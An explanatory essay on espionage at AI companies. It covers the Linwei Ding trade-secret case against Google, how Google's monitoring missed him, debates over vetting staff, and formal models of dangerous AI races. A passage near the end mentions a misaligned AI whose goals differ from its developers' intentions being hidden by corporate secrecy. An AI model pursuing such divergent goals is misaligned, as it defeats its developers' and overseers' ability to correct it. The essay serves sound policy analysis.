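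Part of the problem was timing. Prosecutors based the theft charges on uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from autumn 2023. At an earlier hearing, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). In his ruling, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

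On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction.

Of the motives Assadi discusses, Ding's case mostly supports money, or more exactly career ambition. Ding spent years looking for a better job and then tried to get rich as a founder. The prosecutors' first account was similar. When they charged him in 2024, only with theft, a senior Justice Department official accused him of "secretly trying to go into business with Chinese competitors". They added the espionage counts almost a year later.

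Some evidence suggests that Ding was motivated by nationalism. He applied to a Shanghai government programme for attracting talent, and wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. His presentations to investors mentioned China's national AI policies. But people usually say such things when they want money from a government or from investors who follow its priorities. Like Fuchs, Ding told different audiences different stories. He assured the FBI that he had taken the notes only for his career, though the jury never heard this because the agents had not read him his rights. The acquittal does not rule out patriotism, since the legal question was whether he meant to benefit the Chinese government, and he could have wanted to help China without meaning to help its government.

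Nothing reported from the trial suggests that Ding was blackmailed, coerced or motivated by a belief in open source. Prosecutors also offered no evidence that he had passed the trade-secret files to anyone. Fuchs and Hall, by contrast, delivered what they knew to a foreign intelligence service.

Ding mainly offered his Chinese partners his own expertise. He claimed on one slide that fewer than ten people in the world, including him, could build a computing platform as large as Google's. When Rongshu's chairman asked whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding answered that the documents were, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. Silicon Valley companies routinely hire one another's engineers for their knowledge, and no security system can prevent that.

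Assadi's point about penalties needs some adjustment, because Ding risked more than being fired or sued. He faced up to ten years in prison on each theft count. His actual sentence was much closer to what Assadi expected, and a sentence of under a year is unlikely to deter someone who expects to become a successful founder in another country. Other thieves have received longer sentences. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole missile-detection technology developed for the American government, was sentenced to 46 months after pleading guilty to a single count, according to the Justice Department.

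The American government has since tried to punish the people who backed Ding. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities in October 2026. MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm, had given Zhisuan its first funding in return for a stake. The Chinese government strongly objected to the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Investors with business in America may fear sanctions more than an engineer fears a short prison sentence.

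### How Google missed him

Google's failure has something in common with Groves's. Its security staff were looking for a more ordinary kind of disloyal employee. In early December 2023 they noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. Some of the files contained information about employees, so the investigators suspected that he was about to change jobs and poach colleagues. One of them questioned Ding, who was in China, by video. Ding said he was not looking for work and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. By then he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

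Google's monitoring system recorded about three trillion data points a day on employees' activity. But Ding had copied text and screenshots into a notes app and converted the notes to PDFs, which removed the labels that Google's software used to recognise confidential documents. He also had an intern swipe his badge at the office while he was in China. His laptop's address showed where he really was, but nobody compared it with the badge records. Google acted only in late December, after someone outside the company told it about his presentation in Beijing.

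### Vetting and its costs

The American government tries to detect foreign loyalties when it grants security clearances. In 2021, Assadi noted that the private sector had nothing similar, but he did not simply recommend that companies copy the government. Such screening can easily become prejudice against everyone from a particular country, and it can also fail to detect foreign loyalties.

His example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer whom the United States deported during the Cold War over unproven allegations. The authorities had first kept him in the country for about five years, partly because of what he knew, before letting him leave in 1955. He went on to build missiles for China. The United States thus lost his work, earned his resentment and gave his knowledge to a rival. Chinese engineers still remember the story. One of Ding's colleagues compared their own hardships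 with Qian's on his return from abroad, and Ding replied, "Haha let's stop this topic right here."

Prejudice is still a danger. The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme from the first Trump administration, led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. The Biden administration ended it in 2022. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first of the academics to stand trial. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021) reports that the judge thought Hu had got caught in confusing rules about his work in China, and saw no definite attempt to deceive the government.

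Ding's prosecution raised similar doubts. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the theft convictions stand, and in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reports.

Broad screening works less well when spies are rare. Suppose one employee in a thousand is a spy, which is more than in the Manhattan Project, and screening catches every spy but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag about fifty innocent people for each spy. If it relies heavily on birthplace, most of those fifty will come from the same country.

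Former officials have nonetheless pressed for more protection. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said Chinese intelligence would now be looking at frontier AI developers. H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said two decades of counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) adds that the White House has told security agencies to help protect American AI, but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it has for quantum technology.

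Feith makes the most specific proposals. He wants the government to share classified threat intelligence with frontier AI developers, help them vet staff and support their investigations. Younger companies would get voluntary security assessments and a named official to contact. Only those that take on sensitive government work would face stricter duties. The intelligence agencies would lead the effort together with the FBI and at least four government departments. This may be too many participants, given how much trouble two agencies caused in the Manhattan Project.

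Feith uses Ding as a warning and cites his conviction for economic espionage, which no longer stands. The case is still relevant because Google did lose the documents, but it supports some of Feith's proposals better than others. A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since Ding started talking to the Chinese recruiter only in 2020 and took the first files in 2022. Feith also wants companies to look for undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, while protecting civil liberties. Such checks could have exposed Ding's two outside jobs and the use of his badge in a place he could not have been, and they would apply equally to all employees, wherever they are from.

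Civil-rights groups have had some part in this debate. The House Select Committee on China's *China’s Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026) lists John C. Yang, president of Asian Americans Advancing Justice, as one of three witnesses at a hearing on 25 June, alongside a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the head of State Armor.

Assadi also worries that if only the more careful AI developers vet their staff, the people they reject will go to competitors who care less about both spying and safety. Government help of the kind Feith proposes could reduce this problem within the United States, provided every leading developer used the same standard. It would do nothing about researchers who leave the country, as Qian did.

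## Whether espionage makes an AI race more dangerous, and what secrecy costs

Assadi's case for opposing espionage whichever side gains from it rests on three effects of spying:

- It shrinks the front-runner's lead, which leaves less room to spend effort on safety.
- It makes competitors more hostile, so each will take bigger risks to stop the other from winning.
- It shows competitors how far along the others are, and those who know the race is close are tempted to cut corners.

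Each effect seems to make a catastrophe more likely, so Assadi concludes that, on balance, AI espionage probably increases existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Most of the support for this conclusion comes from a mathematical model.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for everyone.

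Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity. A team with enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with enmity of 0.4 thinks a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The lead is the difference between their capabilities. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − lead. Winning that way is worth just under s − lead to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − enmity) × s. So the laggard will cut corners to win only if

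s − lead > (1 − enmity) × s, which simplifies to s > lead ÷ enmity.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to the lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the laggard to overtake. Choosing less safety would add risk for no benefit, since the leader is already winning. The leader therefore chooses this level, which is the paper's result.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
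|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any spying | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| A spy halves the lead | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Enmity then rises to its maximum | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

These numbers illustrate the model and do not come from real measurements. A lead of 0.6 means the leader could take 60% of the possible precautions and still keep level with a laggard that took none. Nobody knows how to measure a real company's lead in those terms.

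Under the formula, the leader is completely safe if its lead is larger than enmity, so a spy who narrows the gap slightly does no harm. Theft is dangerous when it turns a large lead into a small one, or shrinks a lead that was already small.

In this model, reducing enmity is a remedy alongside guarding secrets, because halving enmity makes up for halving the lead. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which developers promise to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. Suppose both teams in the example pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as winning it themselves. Under the paper's formula, effective enmity then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster after the theft falls back to 25%. This assumption about how much companies value charity is optimistic, but the example shows why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and joint projects.

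### What competitors learn about each other

The model gives less support to Assadi's claim that knowledge of rivals is dangerous. In the model, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. But a company that sends out spies already has some idea of its own capability, so the relevant comparison is between teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's.

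Whether espionage makes an AI race more dangerous depends on enmity and on how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Take two teams with enmity of 0.5. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give an average risk of 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both capabilities are public. If capabilities range from 0 to 3, public knowledge roughly doubles the risk, from 8% to 16%, because teams that can see their rivals take risks whenever the race is close, however strong they are. Teams that know only their own capability take risks only when they are weak, and weak teams rarely win when capabilities vary widely.

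In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck to the model, so the team with the best score does not always win. They call a race "decisive" when a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. In their version, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, because states that discover a large gap between them compete less. They liken the public case to a world where espionage has made secrets impossible to keep. In one calculation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once a performance advantage of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

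Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology builds on an existing one, because effort then produces more predictable results. This would apply to AI if the scaling hypothesis is true. Scaling could therefore make stolen ideas less valuable, as Assadi argues, while making knowledge of a rival's progress more dangerous.

The best historical example of harmful ignorance in "Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance" is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in 1957 that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better spying might have prevented some of this build-up. But the United States had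 more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew the truth.

The Manhattan Project raises the same doubt. Fear of a German bomb drove the British and American programmes, yet Ord notes that the two countries spied surprisingly little on the German one until late in the war. Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. However, learning that a rival is no longer competing does not always make the leader stop. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans still tested their bomb in July.

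### A laggard that gambles

A smaller lead may not always be more dangerous, according to a different model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). In this model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. Deploying a more capable version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster. More knowledge lets a state deploy the same capability more safely. In one illustration, a state that deploys the best version it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, while a state one step ahead can deploy something equally capable with a 1% chance.

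A laggard waits if it has little hope of winning or does not greatly mind losing. A very hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of winning deploys immediately, despite the higher risk. If it catches up, it can compete more safely, which reduces the danger.

Assadi's post, which cites an earlier draft, describes the gambler as a laggard that is far behind. The November 2022 version, still marked preliminary, narrows this to a laggard that is behind but can still win. Hatz summarises the paper as stressing the danger of closely matched competitors, but that is only part of the result. A close race is more dangerous when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, and safer when enmity is high and the laggard is capable.

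Assadi thinks the extra enmity from spying would outweigh any benefit from a closer race. In this model, more enmity never reduces the risk, but under the conditions the paper gives for its main result, two evenly matched states behave the same way whether enmity is moderate or high. So if a theft brought a hostile and capable laggard fully level with the leader, the extra enmity would do no further harm, and the theft would make the race safer.

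Theft is more worrying when it gives a weak laggard a chance of winning but still leaves it behind the leader. Stafford and colleagues warn that greater openness could raise risk dramatically in this way. Their model also assumes that a state catches up by understanding the technology better, but a thief who copies model weights gets the capability without necessarily learning how to use it safely.

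### Moves outside the model

A commenter on LessWrong doubted that any such model could show whether preventing espionage should be a priority, because leaving out even one possible move could make the model badly misleading. For example, a country might start a war if it believed a rival was about to build an overwhelmingly powerful AI, and a company might ask its government to restrict a competitor or resort to commercial dirty tricks. Assadi replied that this scepticism "proves too much", because it would rule out almost any guess about the future, but found the point about missing moves interesting.

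The commenter also asked how a leader could feel safe without knowing that it was ahead. With perfect secrecy and no spies, a cautious leader would assume that its rivals are at least as advanced, which is a reason to put as little as possible into safety. Assadi answered that competitors could know roughly how capable each other's systems are while keeping their methods secret. The leader would then know that it was ahead without spying, and stealing the methods would only shrink the lead and create hostility.

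The commenter's last objection was that spying adds little hostility, since even allies spy on each other. The commenter thought most hostility in an AI race would come from wanting to own the results, or from fearing what the other side would do with them. Assadi accepted that governments expect some spying, but thought that discovering an unsuspected spy in a sensitive position could still do great damage.

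The atomic history gives Assadi only modest support here. The discovery of Alan Nunn May's spying in 1946 may have made the United States less willing to put nuclear weapons under international control, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Spies can also cause hostility through what they find. Ord reports that in February 1945 Soviet intelligence learned that Britain and America were cornering the world's uranium, evidence that the Soviet Union's allies were working against it. Still, the Cold War had many larger causes and, according to the post itself, would have happened anyway.

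Assadi did not answer the last question in the exchange, which was how competitors could disclose their achievements honestly and credibly. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show why this matters in *Racing to Ruin*, which models two firms whose research could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop, but only if the other stops too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point, but if they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain.

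A spy could help firms stop by bringing the news sooner, but trust matters too. If each firm thinks the other is too likely never to stop, both race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. An inspector whom both sides accept would be better than a spy, because an inspector could provide the same information without the hostility that follows when a spy is caught.

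### The case for secrecy and its costs

There is a good argument for meeting espionage with secrecy. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone. Suppose ten well-meaning laboratories discover something dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 65%. They recommend that members defer to the group, which in this case means leaning towards secrecy. Assadi points out that, in their view, other considerations can outweigh this reason.

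Similarly, in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded his colleague Enrico Fermi not to publish on nuclear chain reactions, but could not persuade Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris. The team published two influential articles in March and April, and Ord reports that German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after the second.

Szilard later stopped Fermi from publishing on graphite as a reactor material. German physicists had measured graphite incorrectly and never discovered their mistake, which left them dependent on scarce heavy water. This is weak evidence that secrecy worked, because Soviet physicists had already published the correct finding in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed it.

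Secrecy can also give secrets away. According to Ord, the Soviets noticed in 1940 that the names of leading scientists were disappearing from journals, and realised that America must be working on a bomb. The Smyth Report caused a subtler leak. Officials published it partly because they thought the public in a democracy should know about the bomb, and partly because they expected the Soviets to learn most of its contents anyway. General Groves also wanted a clear line between public and secret information, because thousands of former employees might soon start talking.

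The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans removed the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and the deletion alerted them that the problem was important.

The historian Alex Wellerstein warns that controls on information "don't go away fast" and may not stop a technology from spreading. He would consider secrecy when others are unlikely to discover the information independently, its dangers are large compared with its benefits, and controls can work. Once physicists knew about fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week, so that idea would not have met the first condition. Many AI ideas may not meet it either, because several companies are working on the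 same problems.

Assadi's main worry is that secrecy could hide a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that competition will push companies to deploy powerful systems they do not properly understand. If outsiders cannot examine those systems, fewer people will be able to notice problems. Secrecy may also slow the spread of methods for understanding how models work.

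The atomic programme is a partial precedent. Vannevar Bush, the Roosevelt administration's senior science official, told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord considers this a big mistake, because much of the best thinking about nuclear policy came from them.

Outside evaluators could reduce the harms of secrecy if AI companies let them inspect otherwise secret systems. This would also partly answer the question left open on LessWrong. An evaluator could confirm what a company had achieved, or report a dangerous system, without publishing how the company built it.

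But the company would want to keep technical details out of the published report, so readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, which a foreign government might not do. Evaluators with deep access could also leak secrets, although a few more people would add little risk at a company with thousands of employees.

Ord instead uses the atomic spies to argue against a proposal to develop more powerful AI first and leave most safety work until just before it reaches general intelligence, as some people have suggested. Ord argues that even with security as strong as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak about two months to two years after each breakthrough. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving almost no time for safety work.

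The range comes from one unusually successful spying operation, and a leaked idea takes time to become a finished technology. The Soviets had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945 but did not test one until 1949. But an AI company that already has enough chips might use a stolen idea much sooner. Ord therefore thinks developers must work on safety and control alongside capabilities, rather than wait for a secure lead they may never have.
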